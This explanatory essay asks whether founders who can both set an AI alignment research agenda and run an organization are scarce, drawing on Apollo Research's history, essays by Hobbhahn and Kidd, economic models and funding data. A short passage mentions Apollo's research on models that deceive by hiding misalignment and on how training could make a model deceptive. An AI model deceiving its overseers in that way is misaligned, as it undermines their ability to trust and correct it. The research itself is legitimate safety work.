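# Are founders who can both lead alignment research and run an organization scarce?

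## What is the claim about founders, and what does a founder have to do?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build powerful AI systems that pursue the goals people give them without causing harm. A late 2023 profile in the magazine Prospect gave a similar definition and an example of the difficulty. Training a system to tell the truth can easily teach it to tell people what they want to hear instead. Some researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model, an approach called interpretability. Others treat the model as a black box and test how it behaves. Alignment is part of a wider field, AI safety, that also includes policy work and the training of new researchers.

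The usual claim is that few people can both set a credible research agenda and build an organization to carry it out, which limits how many organizations the alignment field can have. A founder, here, is a person who starts an organization and is responsible for its direction, money and staff in its first years. The field is small. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just co-founded Apollo Research, worked from a guess of 100 to 500 people employed full time on alignment when he wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). In the discussion under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, put the number of organizations promoting AI safety at about 150. Both men want more organizations, and both have named the supply of founders as a possible obstacle.

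### Where the research happens and who pays for it

How much a founder has to build depends on the setting. A professor who starts an alignment group already has an employer and a payroll office, and mainly needs an idea and a grant. Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a summary of a session on faculty funding, mentions a $500,000 grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences to three of the university's researchers for AI safety work. The head of an alignment team inside a large AI company, such as Google DeepMind, also starts with most of the organization in place.

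An independent nonprofit institute has no parent organization to support it and usually little to sell. Redwood Research, for example, runs mostly on a $36m grant (The Next Web, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, 2026). Other groups fall in between. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026), Andrew Draganov and Erin Robertson describe setting up an eight-person alignment team within an existing London organization, Arcadia Impact. Apollo Research began as a project under a nonprofit host and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its legal form. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its work was growing and it could not meet that demand at scale as a nonprofit.

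Much of the money for independent work comes from a handful of philanthropic funders. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy, and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the total on the bulletin's list. The bulletin lists $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, and $3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. These figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another. Governments also fund this work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs an Alignment Project that had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. Apollo now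 has investors as well.

### The founder's first two years

The claim is that founders with both research vision and management ability are scarce. Research vision is the ability to choose and defend a research agenda that informed people find worth funding and joining. A research agenda is a set of linked questions, with reasons why answering them would make advanced AI safer. Management ability means being able to hire, direct, keep and dismiss people, plan finances, and get work finished through others.

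Research vision is close to what MATS Research called research taste, the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, the MATS interviewers thought research taste was perhaps the most essential skill in technical work and the hardest to cultivate. A founder also has to persuade other people to risk their money or careers on that judgment.

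| Task in the first two years | Ability it calls for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an agenda | Research vision | Somebody must say which questions matter and why |
| Convince funders | Both | Funders weigh the research and the team's capacity to deliver it |
| Hire the first five people | Both | Judging candidates takes research judgement; finding and closing them takes management |
| Supervise the research | Both | The supervisor has to see errors in the work and also keep people moving |
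| Handle money and law | Management ability | Budgets, contracts and legal form have little to do with the science |
| Decide what to stop | Both | Someone must recognize a dead end and then move people off it |

Apollo's leaders published their opening plan and a fairly frank account of their first year, so Apollo is a good example of these tasks in practice. But it is a single organization that survived, and the account is its own, so it is much better evidence of what the tasks are than of how often founders fail at them.

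Apollo Research launched in 2023 with a research agenda already in place. In its founding announcement, it argued that many catastrophic scenarios involve deception, in which a model hides that it is misaligned, and that better ways of detecting deception would help with many other problems. It therefore planned to work on interpretability and behavioural tests. Hobbhahn advises that a new group can instead spend a year or so replicating and extending other people's work while it develops its own agenda. If he is right, founders need less research vision at the start than the claim usually implies, though they will need it eventually.

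Convincing funders took more of the leaders' time than they had planned, and Apollo Research (2024) reported that fundraising took a significant share of their time away from the work itself. In its first year, Apollo had seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It had announced a shortfall of $1.4 million for that year and said it could use $7–10 million beyond what it had. When some people worried that Apollo was growing too fast, it replied in *Apollo Research*, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, that its agenda was short of experiments rather than ideas, that many of the team had worked together before, and that it could manage more people. The first reason concerns the research and the other two concern the organization, and it is hard to see either kind working alone.

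Apollo began with an unusually large team and grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Slow funding kept it from making firm offers quickly or matching industry pay, so it lost some candidates to industry jobs. Draganov and Robertson paid 50 applicants about $200 each, or about $10,000 in total, to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and then graded the proposals anonymously. Applicants had to explain a gap in current safety research, how they would approach it, and how they would get the results to people who could use them. Draganov thought this test and the references would have been enough to judge research ability, and that interviews were useful mostly for judging fit. An experienced recruiter could run this process, but grading the proposals takes someone who can tell a good research idea from a merely plausible one.

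The people MATS interviewed felt the shortage most in supervision. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality drops, so organizations hire only people who need little guidance. Apollo had trouble with supervision too. Its interpretability team tried to develop a new framework and a new technique from scratch in about nine months, and moved to large models before it was sure of the results on toy ones. The parts were hard to check separately, so the team took longer than expected to learn whether the whole approach worked. The empirical results were mostly negative.

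Financial and legal work needs much less scientific judgement, but it can take a long time. Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities. A fiscal sponsor is an established organization that hosts a new one, manages its funding and helps with operations. Apollo expected to leave after six to twelve months but stayed for more than two and a half years. As it left, it hired a firm to value its intellectual property, bought that property from the nonprofit side at the assessed price, and created board seats for directors with a special mandate to put the mission first. Apollo had a chief operating officer on its founding team, but many groups do not. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* suggests that researchers who found organizations often end up doing the operations themselves in the first year, at the expense of research that only they can do. Its author has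 twelve years of operations experience in other sectors but says they are new to this one. The claim is an impression that an operations specialist might be expected to have, but it fits Apollo's complaint about fundraising.

Finally, a founder has to decide what to stop. Apollo set out to show, from start to finish, how ordinary outcome-based training could make a model deceptive. The project turned out to be far larger than expected, and the leaders cut it down to a small part of the original question. They still think ambitious projects are right but say they should have scaled down sooner. Scaling down requires a founder to judge whether a research question can be answered, and also to do the ordinary management work of telling people that their project is about to shrink.

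### What Hobbhahn and Kidd assert

Hobbhahn came to founding from research. Hobbhahn's CV lists a master's in machine learning at Tübingen, doctoral work there from 2020 to 2023, and a part-time fellowship at Epoch, a group that studies AI trends. He was 27 when Prospect profiled him. His remark about founders takes up two sentences of a long essay, most of which argues that the field wastes talent for want of places to employ it. Asking how the field had ended up with so little capacity, he offered four guesses:

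- Funding had fallen, partly because of the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX.
- Funders had seen few organizations that could use large sums well.
- People with both the entrepreneurial skill to build an organization and the technical talent to steer its agenda "may just be fairly rare".
- Earlier grants had disappointed funders and made them cautious.

He gave no count or evidence for the guess about rare people, and he did not rank the four. Elsewhere in the essay he said that people can learn to lead research and that good management is hard but doable, so he does not seem to think the pool is fixed and tiny. He warned readers that he was biased because he had just started an organization.

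Kidd takes a stronger position than Hobbhahn, who wondered whether enough people have the abilities. Kidd worries that people who could found organizations do something else. He took a physics doctorate in Australia, joined the first small MATS cohort as a participant, and was soon helping to run the programme. It grew from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, according to BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. In his essay, he writes that the field gives founders less status than researchers, that this pushes would-be founders out, and that the loss "bottlenecks our capacity to scale". He names founders and training programmes as the main constraints on a tenfold to hundredfold expansion.

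The two men also mean different things by "founder". Kidd includes people who start training programmes and shared offices, who may never need a research agenda of their own. A critic who replied under the essay was unsure whom he meant and suggested that the obvious founders in AI safety were those of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered with a list that included Redwood, Apollo and MATS itself, and conceded that people who found research organizations often should be leading research papers. He had labelled the essay "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, and had declared his interest as a founder. According to his own profile, he now has a further interest as a board member of Catalyze Impact, which runs an incubator for new safety organizations.

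*Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (2026), which announced a page for founders on AISafety.com, opens with the view that a lack of organizations is at least part of what holds the field back. The page came largely from a suggestion by Kidd, so the announcement is weaker corroboration than it would be from an independent source.

### Three claims that often travel together

Much of the talk about scarce founders runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

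1. Few people have both research vision and management ability.
2. A new alignment organization needs one person who has both.
3. The scarcity of such people is what limits the number of organizations.

Founders with both abilities could be rare without this doing any harm, if two people can divide the job between them. Apollo launched with a director, a separate research and strategy lead and a chief operating officer, which is some reason to doubt that its founding depended on one person having both abilities. However, Kidd lists eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn. The list shows that people who found safety organizations often do research, but not who handled the hiring and budgets. The MATS team has remarked that most organizations start with one person who has a new agenda while everyone else carries it out, but this doesn't establish that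 the person can also run the organization.

Even if the combination is rare and every organization needs one person who has it, it might not be the binding constraint, meaning the only input that would raise output now if there were more of it. If twenty people in the world could found an alignment organization, but funders had the money and staff time to back only five, finding another twenty would change nothing. Founders could also be the constraint without the abilities being rare. That is close to Kidd's version, in which capable people exist but choose other work, and the remedy would be more status and money for founders rather than better ways to find or train them.

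The three claims need different evidence, and the sections below take them in turn. Testing whether these founders are rare means estimating how many people have both abilities and asking why there might be few. Testing whether one person must have both means looking at organizations led by pairs, by researchers and by professional managers, in alignment and in older fields such as biotech. The claim about limits is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would happen if there were more founders.

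## Why would people with both abilities be rare?

People with both abilities would be rare even if doing research made nobody a worse manager. In an invented example, of 1,000 people who might work on alignment, 50 can set a research agenda and 100 can run an organization. If the two abilities are unrelated, 10% of the agenda-setters can run an organization, the same share as in the whole group, so 5 people can do both.

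The number of people with both abilities could be anywhere from 0, if no agenda-setter could manage, to 50, if all of them could, rather than 5. A correlation coefficient is the usual measure of how two traits are linked. It is positive when they tend to go together, negative when they tend to exclude each other, and 0 when they are unrelated. When both abilities are this uncommon, a coefficient of −0.08 is enough to reduce the number from 5 to 0, and +0.08 doubles it to 10. A survey of 200 people could not reliably distinguish either value from zero.

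The other 45 agenda-setters could still start organizations if they found partners to run them. There would be enough partners, because 95 people can manage but cannot set an agenda. If a share *m* of the 45 find one, the field gets 5 + 45*m* organizations, which is 14 when *m* is 20%. The table repeats this calculation for other degrees of overlap between the two abilities, keeping *m* at 20%.

| Correlation between the abilities | People with both | Organizations when *m* = 20% |
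|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.23 | 20 | 26 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 50 |

Without the five people who have both abilities, the field would have four fewer organizations, while raising *m* from 20% to 40% would add nine. Unless the two abilities are strongly correlated, the number of organizations depends more on how easily people find partners than on how many people have both abilities. This calculation assumes that a pair does the job as well as one person would, which is far from certain.

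The real field is smaller than 1,000 people. If it has 500, Hobbhahn's upper guess, the same invented shares give two or three people with both abilities and about seven organizations. Kidd counts about 150 organizations. His count is later and much broader, since it includes training programmes that need no agenda of their own, but the gap is still large. Either the invented shares are too low, many founders come from outside the field, or many founders do not have both abilities.

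### Lazear's model of who founds

The arithmetic covers who could found an organization but not who would want to. The labour economist Edward Lazear modelled that choice in *Entrepreneurship* (2003), arguing that founders are generalists, who may not excel at anything but are competent at many things. He compared two people who each scored 1200 in total on the SAT, the American college entrance test, one with 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part, and the other with 600 in each. He expected the second to be more likely to found a business. Founders can hire specialists, but they need to know enough about each field to tell good applicants from bad ones.

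In the simplest version, each person has two skills, *x*1 and *x*2, which here can stand for research and management. A specialist uses only the better skill and earns max(*x*1, *x*2). A founder needs both, so the weaker skill sets the limit, and the founder earns λ·min(*x*1, *x*2), where λ is the market value of a founder's talent. The multiplier λ has to be above 1, because otherwise nobody would earn more as a founder than as a specialist.

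If λ = 2, a person with a research skill of 9 and a management skill of 3 earns 9 as a researcher and 2 × 3 = 6 as a founder, so this person stays in research. A person with a research skill of 6 and a management skill of 5 earns 6 as a researcher and 2 × 5 = 10 as a founder, so this person founds an organization despite being the weaker researcher.

Now suppose that employers double what they pay for research skill and nothing else changes. The second person can earn 12 as a researcher and only 10 as a founder, so they stay a researcher. At λ = 2 nobody gains by founding, since even someone with 6 in both skills would earn 12 either way. Everyone's skills are the same as before, but anyone who judged the supply of founding ability by counting founders would conclude that it had disappeared.

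The value of λ also differs between fields. Lazear expected it to be low where a manager can't easily check other people's work, because a capable person then gains less by directing others. Alignment research looks like such a field. Apollo, for example, waited a long time to learn whether its interpretability work had succeeded. Lazear also expected few founders where the two skills seldom go together. Great artists are rarely good at business, so most artists have someone else manage them. A person who can follow a complicated insurance policy can probably keep accounts too, so there are many small insurance agencies. It is hard to say whether alignment is more like art or insurance. Designing a research programme has something in common with planning an organization's work, but little in common with dismissing people or negotiating leases.

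Each additional required skill that is unrelated to the others makes founders scarcer. If founders also had to be able to raise money, and half of all people could, only two or three of the five people in the invented example would qualify. In most markets, a shortage of founders partly corrects itself, because λ rises and more people choose to found organizations. But an independent alignment nonprofit has no shares to give its founder, so λ rises only if funders decide to raise it.

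The model also implies that someone who plans to remain a specialist gains nothing by improving a second skill, while a would-be founder should usually work on their weaker skill first. A researcher who never expects to found an organization therefore has little reason to learn to manage. People with both abilities could be scarce partly because founding is unattractive.

### Do generalists really found more often?

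Lazear tested the idea with a survey of people who had passed through Stanford's business school. About 5,000 people, or about 40% of those surveyed, described every job they had held. For each job, he counted the different roles the person had filled before it. People with fewer than three earlier roles were founders in 3% of their next jobs, compared with 10% after 3 to 16 roles and 29% after more than 16. Older people have had time for more roles, but the pattern held when he controlled for age and year of graduation. Each extra role added almost one percentage point to the chance of founding, which averaged 6.6%.

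These results may not apply to scientists, because they come from business graduates, most of whom had already chosen a generalist's degree. The results are also about who starts a business and don't show which founders do well. Among graduates who had started businesses, taking a wider range of courses did not reliably predict their highest earnings.

A bigger problem is that people who collect many roles may differ from others in ways that the survey did not measure. Silva (2006), in *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur*, tested this with Italian job histories covering about 5,200 spells of work. When he compared different people, he found an effect similar to Lazear's, with each additional role raising the chance of being an entrepreneur by about 2.5 percentage points. The effect vanished when he compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of fixed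 traits such as inborn talent. The number of roles that people would fill over their whole career also predicted founding better than the number they had filled so far. Silva concluded that being a generalist matters as an innate trait, and that acquiring more skills does not turn people into founders.

Later German evidence points the other way. *Does skill balancing prepare for entrepreneurship?* (2022) found that people who were forced to change jobs, and whose new work widened their skills, were more likely to go on to start a business. Because they had not set out to prepare for founding, this is better evidence that skills matter than a comparison of people who chose their own careers. However, people forced out of a job may also start a business because they have no better option.

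Another explanation for the varied careers is that some people like variety and get bored working for others. In *Entrepreneurs, Jacks of all trades or Hobos?* (2011), Åstebro and Thompson compared 830 independent inventors with 300 members of the general public. The inventors who had become entrepreneurs had more varied work histories, as Lazear expected. But varied work was associated with lower household income, which fits restlessness better than a valuable mix of skills. Of all these groups, inventors are probably the closest to alignment researchers, though most of them weren't trying to run a laboratory.

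Generalists seem to start businesses more often, but the studies disagree about why. Much of this work also counts anyone self-employed as an entrepreneur, and Silva's entrepreneurs include people with no employees. A self-employed translator needs much less management ability than the head of a fifteen-person institute.

### Are people who worry about AI too cautious to found?

Kidd expects the two abilities to be negatively related. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he writes that the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI tend to be sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, whereas founders have to win over investors and release early products before everything is ready. He also blames the field's origins in effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and rationalism (which tries to reason more accurately). He says the founders of these movements were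 mostly academics and individual technical workers, and that the movements' cultures admire a lone researcher's original contribution more than the ability to raise money and lead large groups.

This is a claim about who enters the field. If Kidd is right, the 1,000 people in the example include fewer than 100 capable managers, because many people of that sort were never interested in AI safety or did not feel they belonged in it. If there were 50 capable managers and the two abilities were unrelated, two or three people would have both, instead of five. Kidd offers no data on temperament, so the idea rests on his experience of running a training programme, though he has seen a great many people through it.

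Some evidence on self-employment in general suggests that cautious people are less likely to become founders. *Risk, balanced skills and entrepreneurship* (Hsieh, Parker and van Praag, 2016) uses a survey of 3,002 Dutch master's graduates, taken about two years after they finished. The survey asked what they would pay for a 10% chance of winning €1,000, which would be worth €100 to someone indifferent to risk. Those in ordinary jobs offered about €25 on average, and the self-employed about €33. With other differences held constant, a graduate one standard deviation less risk-averse (a fairly ordinary gap between two people) was 38% more likely to be self-employed. Only 2.8% of the sample were self-employed, so this is an increase from about 2.3% to a little over 3%.

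The same researchers found that caution can also make self-employment slightly more likely, because risk-averse students tended to build more balanced skills, perhaps to avoid depending on a single line of work. But caution explained less than 1% of the differences in balance, so its direct effect on self-employment easily outweighs this one. Åstebro and Thompson, who asked specifically about attitudes to business risks, found that cautious people had less varied careers. Other research on risk and founding is also mixed, and Hsieh and colleagues cite many psychological studies that found no difference between entrepreneurs and other people.

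So if people in AI safety are more cautious than average, they probably start organizations somewhat less often, but an effect of this size would not come close to eliminating founders. They also may not be cautious in the relevant way. The Dutch lottery measured how cautious people are with their own money, and someone who is very worried about human extinction may be quite relaxed about losing a salary. The worry might even be a reason to take the risk.

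### Status, training and pay

Kidd's second explanation is that the rewards go to researchers. He says research roles often bring higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, as well as more status. His examples are mostly about attention. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours interviews founders on its podcast almost only when they also do research, and he says its career page on founding feels unfinished. He also complains that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations, which makes founding look unpromising. In Lazear's model, all of this raises the specialist's reward or lowers λ.

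None of this evidence measures what founders and researchers in the field actually earn. Kidd's list of successful founders who do research also slightly weakens the point about status, because it suggests that a researcher can found an organization and keep the prestige of research. People who start training programmes and shared offices, as Kidd did, are more likely to lose status.

Training programmes may also skew which kinds of researchers are available. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS places people mostly as "Iterators", its term for people good at running and refining experiments. The share of "Connectors", who can turn theory into new lines of empirical work, seems to have fallen, though he thinks their number has grown with the programme. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. The evidence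 he cited for rising quality was technical, including coding test scores, mentors' ratings and later jobs.

A critic in that discussion complained that the typical participant had become worse at explaining why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, attributing the change to a shift from theoretical to empirical research, and said MATS had often tried strategy workshops but few participants took much interest. If the critic is even partly right, the programme produces people who can carry out a research agenda but few who can set one.

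If research and management ability are unrelated, a programme that selects only for research skill will have about the same share of capable managers among its graduates as any other group, so training more researchers yields more people with both abilities. But a programme that accepts 4% of applicants may reject someone with moderate research skill and strong management ability, the (6, 5) of Lazear's model, who would make a good founder.

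Salaries at AI companies are the explanation with the best numbers behind it. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, gives the figure for a workforce of about 4,000. The average presumably covers account managers as well as researchers, according to Futurism's *Well Stocked*, so it is a poor guide to what a researcher earns. The rough estimates in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) are more useful:

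- about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher
- about $1 million for a typical researcher at a leading AI company
- more than $30 million for the most sought-after researchers.

The top figure comes from news reports. According to Fortune (2026), companies are competing hardest for fewer than 1,000 research scientists, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that Meta offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman runs a competitor that was trying to keep its staff, so his claim deserves some caution. But pay has been high for a long time. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* (2026) puts DeepMind's staff costs at around $345,000 per employee in 2014, top pay in the industry at $500,000 by 2017, and packages for the most senior engineers above $700,000 by about 2023. These figures measure different things, but all date from the years when people were founding today's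 safety organizations.

The best-paid researchers need not be vastly better than the rest to earn far more. Epoch AI explains the pay gap with economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar effect. Pay becomes very unequal when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. A small improvement to a model with almost a billion users is worth a great deal. Companies also have limited computing power for experiments, so someone who knows which ones to run is valuable. That skill is close to the research vision a founder needs, and a philanthropic funder would have trouble matching what a company will pay for it.

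Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year at a company or $250,000 as the founder of a nonprofit (the second figure is invented). To make up the difference, the independence, status or good done as a founder would have to be worth at least $750,000 a year to that person. Many people in AI safety value such things highly. But every researcher on a nonprofit's staff faces the same tradeoff, so high company salaries may explain why nonprofits are short of people in general without explaining why they are short of founders.

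High salaries at AI companies would make people with both abilities rarer among potential founders only if the salaries attracted them more strongly than people with one ability, and perhaps they do. Lazear's model assumes that an employer pays only for a person's better skill. But Epoch AI notes that many top researchers also manage teams, and that this may be part of what their employers are paying for. It expects pay to rise most for people with research judgement and experience managing research, as more of the work becomes supervising AI agents. If so, companies will bid for the same combination that a new alignment organization needs. Some of these people will still lead alignment teams inside companies, so alignment research may lose less than the number of independent organizations suggests.

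AI security startups offer a hint that the scarcity has more to do with reward than with a lack of ability. Kidd lists several that launched in 2025 with venture capital, such as AISLE, Theorem and Virtue AI. Investors could offer founders a stake in these companies, and founders came forward. Still, these companies have products to sell, and a founder can build a good security product without deciding which questions in alignment matter most.

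### Should founders in this field be risk-averse?

One reader replied to Kidd that founders in AI safety ought to be cautious, so the field should not try to correct for their caution. Someone who invests in many start-ups does well by backing bold founders, because each investment can lose only the money put in, while one great success can pay for dozens of failures. But a bad safety organization, on this view, can do damage far beyond the size of its grant. It might speed up dangerous AI development or discredit the cause with governments. If the worst outcomes are as large as the best ones, funding many bold founders does not guarantee a good result.

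The reader also pointed to the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that twenty people each consider starting the same risky project and nineteen correctly conclude that it would do harm. The project still goes ahead because the twentieth misjudges it. Encouraging bold founders makes this more likely. A founder with one project is also worse placed to take such gambles than a funder with many.

Kidd answered that a new safety organization would find it fairly hard to do much harm, because so much of the economy is already working to make AI more capable. He made exceptions for anyone starting a new frontier AI company or a toxic campaigning group. He also said that even if founders should be cautious, the field should do more for the few competent people who want to found something.

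The critic who had complained about MATS thought that encouraging young people to found safety organizations would mostly produce companies selling training environments to the large AI developers. He guessed that this would make things worse, but he was not confident. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The critic expected many more such companies within a year or two and offered to bet on it.

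The disagreement is about the size of the harm, so counting organizations does not settle it. If each of the two companies did as much harm as 75 ordinary safety organizations did good, the two would cancel out the good done by all 150. Kidd would say that a small company in a crowded market could not plausibly do that much harm. That is probably true of most new research groups, which mainly publish papers and run tests, but much less convincing for companies that sell to AI developers.

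Kidd attributes the shortage to people's unwillingness to risk their own careers, whereas the reply is about people who would risk everyone else's safety. Funders can reduce founders' career risk without encouraging them to take risks with safety, for example by guaranteeing a new founder two years' salary while still asking hard questions about what the organization might do wrong.

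## What evidence is there that founders are in short supply?

Nobody has published a count of people who can both lead alignment research and run an organization, or of people who tried to found an AI safety organization and gave up. A late April 2026 review of about three years of public writing on hiring in the field found anecdotes about scarce leaders and founders, but no solid data to confirm or refute them. The reviewer guessed that low tens of AI safety organizations start each year, that somewhat fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. The reviewer thought the field could probably use more founders, but that there might already be enough potential founders and too little support for them.

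The reviewer, who had been around AI safety for only four months, warned that much of the public evidence comes from a few people who write a lot, particularly Kidd and his colleagues at MATS. Kidd has roles at both MATS and Catalyze Impact and advises Halcyon Futures, which backs new organizations in the field, so some of the testimony is less independent than it looks. Reports of a founder shortage from a training programme, an incubator and a popular essay might reflect a single well-informed opinion.

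The same reviewer found complaints of shortages almost everywhere, including of senior researchers, research managers, grantmakers (the funders' staff who investigate and recommend grants), heads of operations, and people who understand both policy and the technology. This complicates the claim about founders. If every experienced role is hard to fill, founders could be hard to find simply because the field is young and has few experienced people.

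### Hundreds of applicants, almost none suitable

The most specific figures come from two organizations that train people for the field: Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, and Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley. In April 2026 they reported that an advertisement for a research job tends to attract dozens of qualified applicants. One for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, but often only zero to five meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Kairos and Constellation also listed founders of research and other organizations among the hardest roles to fill.

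They had run training programmes for two years, done their own hiring, and talked to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. That gives them a good view of the field, but they based the figure of zero to five on their experience and on anecdotes from organizations they know, not on a count of vacancies.

They also had an interest in the conclusion, because they were announcing a programme to train the people they said were missing. Constellation describes this programme, the Generator Residency, as a three-month, in-person residency for AI safety generalists. It planned to take 15 to 30 people from mid-June to the end of August 2026, have them pitch and run their own projects, and help some of those projects become new organizations. It aimed for most residents who wanted a job to have one at a suitable organization within twelve months, so nobody can judge the results until the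 summer of 2027. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, since people who see a shortage are also the most likely to start a programme to fix it.

An employer may find only zero to five suitable applicants even if none of the requirements is rare. Suppose 300 people apply for a job with three unrelated requirements, and one in five applicants meets each requirement. About 2 would meet all three (300 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the employer taught AI safety on the job instead of requiring it, 12 would be suitable. Kairos and Constellation would reply that roles such as programme management need this knowledge, but that finance and law roles don't, and they think experienced outsiders do well there. They may be right, but part of the scarcity would still come from the job description.

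Vacancies also measure hiring, and people don't usually become founders by answering a job advertisement. Someone who could found an institute may not want to be an early employee at one, and so would not apply. An excellent programme manager who does apply may not want to found anything.

The vacancies are much better evidence about the supply of partners. In the invented example of 1,000 people, the number of organizations depended heavily on *m*, the share of agenda-setters who find a partner to run the organization with. If organizations that already have money and a reputation can't find managers who understand AI safety, a researcher with only an idea will have even more trouble, and *m* is low. The shortage that Kairos and Constellation describe might therefore limit the number of new organizations even if many people had research vision.

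Vacancy counts can also understate a shortage of leaders. The reviewer had heard of a few organizations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader. When a director leaves and the search for a successor fails, a researcher may take over out of duty. The post is then no longer vacant, but the organization may have turned a good researcher into a reluctant manager. Nobody knows how often this happens. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by surveying current directors about whether they had wanted the job and who else the board had considered.

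### Applications that never arrive

Late in 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team made a similar complaint. The funder had supported dozens of projects over ten years, but the team thought most of the activities that would help the world cope with advanced AI still had no significant project working on them. It said the main reason was that neither Coefficient Giving nor other funders receive promising applications for most of this work.

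The team's examples are informative about which founders were missing. They included:

- policy work in countries that the field has neglected
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real use
- security software that would help companies stop thieves from copying a model
- better systems for reporting incidents
- technology for verifying that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

Few of these projects need an alignment research agenda. A person who sets up an incident-reporting body needs expertise and political sense, but doesn't have to persuade anyone that a new theory of deception is worth five years of work. The team's complaint is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI safety projects in general lack founders, but much weaker evidence that founders who can lead alignment research are scarce.

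The team complained that founders were in short supply while it was hiring recruiters to search for them. It also expected the main difficulty in filling the recruiting job to be getting enough qualified applicants. It may well have been right both times, but we learn little about what is special about founders when a funder makes the same complaint about its own vacancies as about its grants.

In an interview with Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd gave some support from outside Coefficient Giving for the claim that founders are in short supply. Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, try to fill the gaps that Coefficient Giving leaves, and Kidd said they struggle to find anything worth funding that it has not already funded. But he also said that many things that should get funding don't. Both can be true if there are good projects that funders can't recognize. Kidd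 said a researcher can publish a well-cited paper and get a reference from a senior scientist, but it is not at all clear what a founder should do to get noticed.

A high bar is one of at least three other reasons why a funder might receive few promising applications. The funder judges which applications are promising, so their number depends on the funder as well as on the founders. Suppose a funder scores 100 proposals on a 10-point scale, and 4 score at least 8 while 15 score at least 7. With a bar of 8, the funder would report a severe shortage. With a bar of 7, it would report a healthy field from the same applicants. A high bar may be sensible, but then the shortage is of founders who clear that bar.

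Another reason is that founders may not want to do the projects the funder has in mind. People usually start organizations to pursue their own ideas, rather than to fill gaps a funder has listed. Coefficient Giving seems to know this, because it reshapes projects around the strengths and views of the founders it recruits.

Some capable people may also not realize that they could get funding to start an organization. Coefficient Giving's 2025 request for technical proposals, on which it expected to spend about $40 million in five months, included seed funding for new research organizations. But the request also covered much smaller expenses, such as credits for using AI models, and Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the focus on individual researchers overshadowed the offer to organizations.

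Coefficient Giving has since made the offer much more prominent with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organizations and work on basic problems "that no one owns". It offers $2 million to $20 million in seed funding for 18 to 36 months, and $20 million to $200 million or more for larger projects. It also invites founders to budget proper salaries for themselves, and says that it considers talent the most important constraint.

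Project Tailwind could therefore be a useful test, if Coefficient Giving publishes how many people apply and how good they are. Many strong proposals would suggest that founders had been waiting for a clear offer and enough money. If only a few weak proposals arrive, that would be better evidence of scarcity than anything available now, although a high bar could also produce that result.

### How many organizations start each year

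Counting organizations avoids some of these problems, because an organization either exists or doesn't. A public list dated September 2025 has 70 entries for technical AI safety and 45 for policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, with a founding year for each. The table shows the number of entries by founding year, leaving out one organization that appears twice on the technical list. A few organizations are on both lists and are counted in both columns.

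| Year | New technical organizations | New non-technical organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

These numbers fit the guess of low tens a year. The total number of technical organizations has grown at about 24% a year since 2010, according to a curve that the list's compiler fitted to the data. But the number of new ones each year rose sharply until 2022 and has been roughly level since. The 2025 figure is low partly because the year was not over and partly because new organizations take time to become known.

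At MATS, according to Kidd's essay, applications from would-be mentors have grown by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from would-be fellows by 1.8, but the number of researchers who end up working in the field has grown by a factor of only 1.25. At that rate, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, short of the tenfold to hundredfold growth he wants. More people want to do safety research each year, but the number of new places where they could do it has not kept up.

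A shortage of founders would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of money or of funders' time. Some of the growth in applications may also come from people who apply to several programmes at once or have little chance of getting into any. The list gives only one staff figure per organization, so it can't show whether existing organizations have grown and absorbed the extra researchers.

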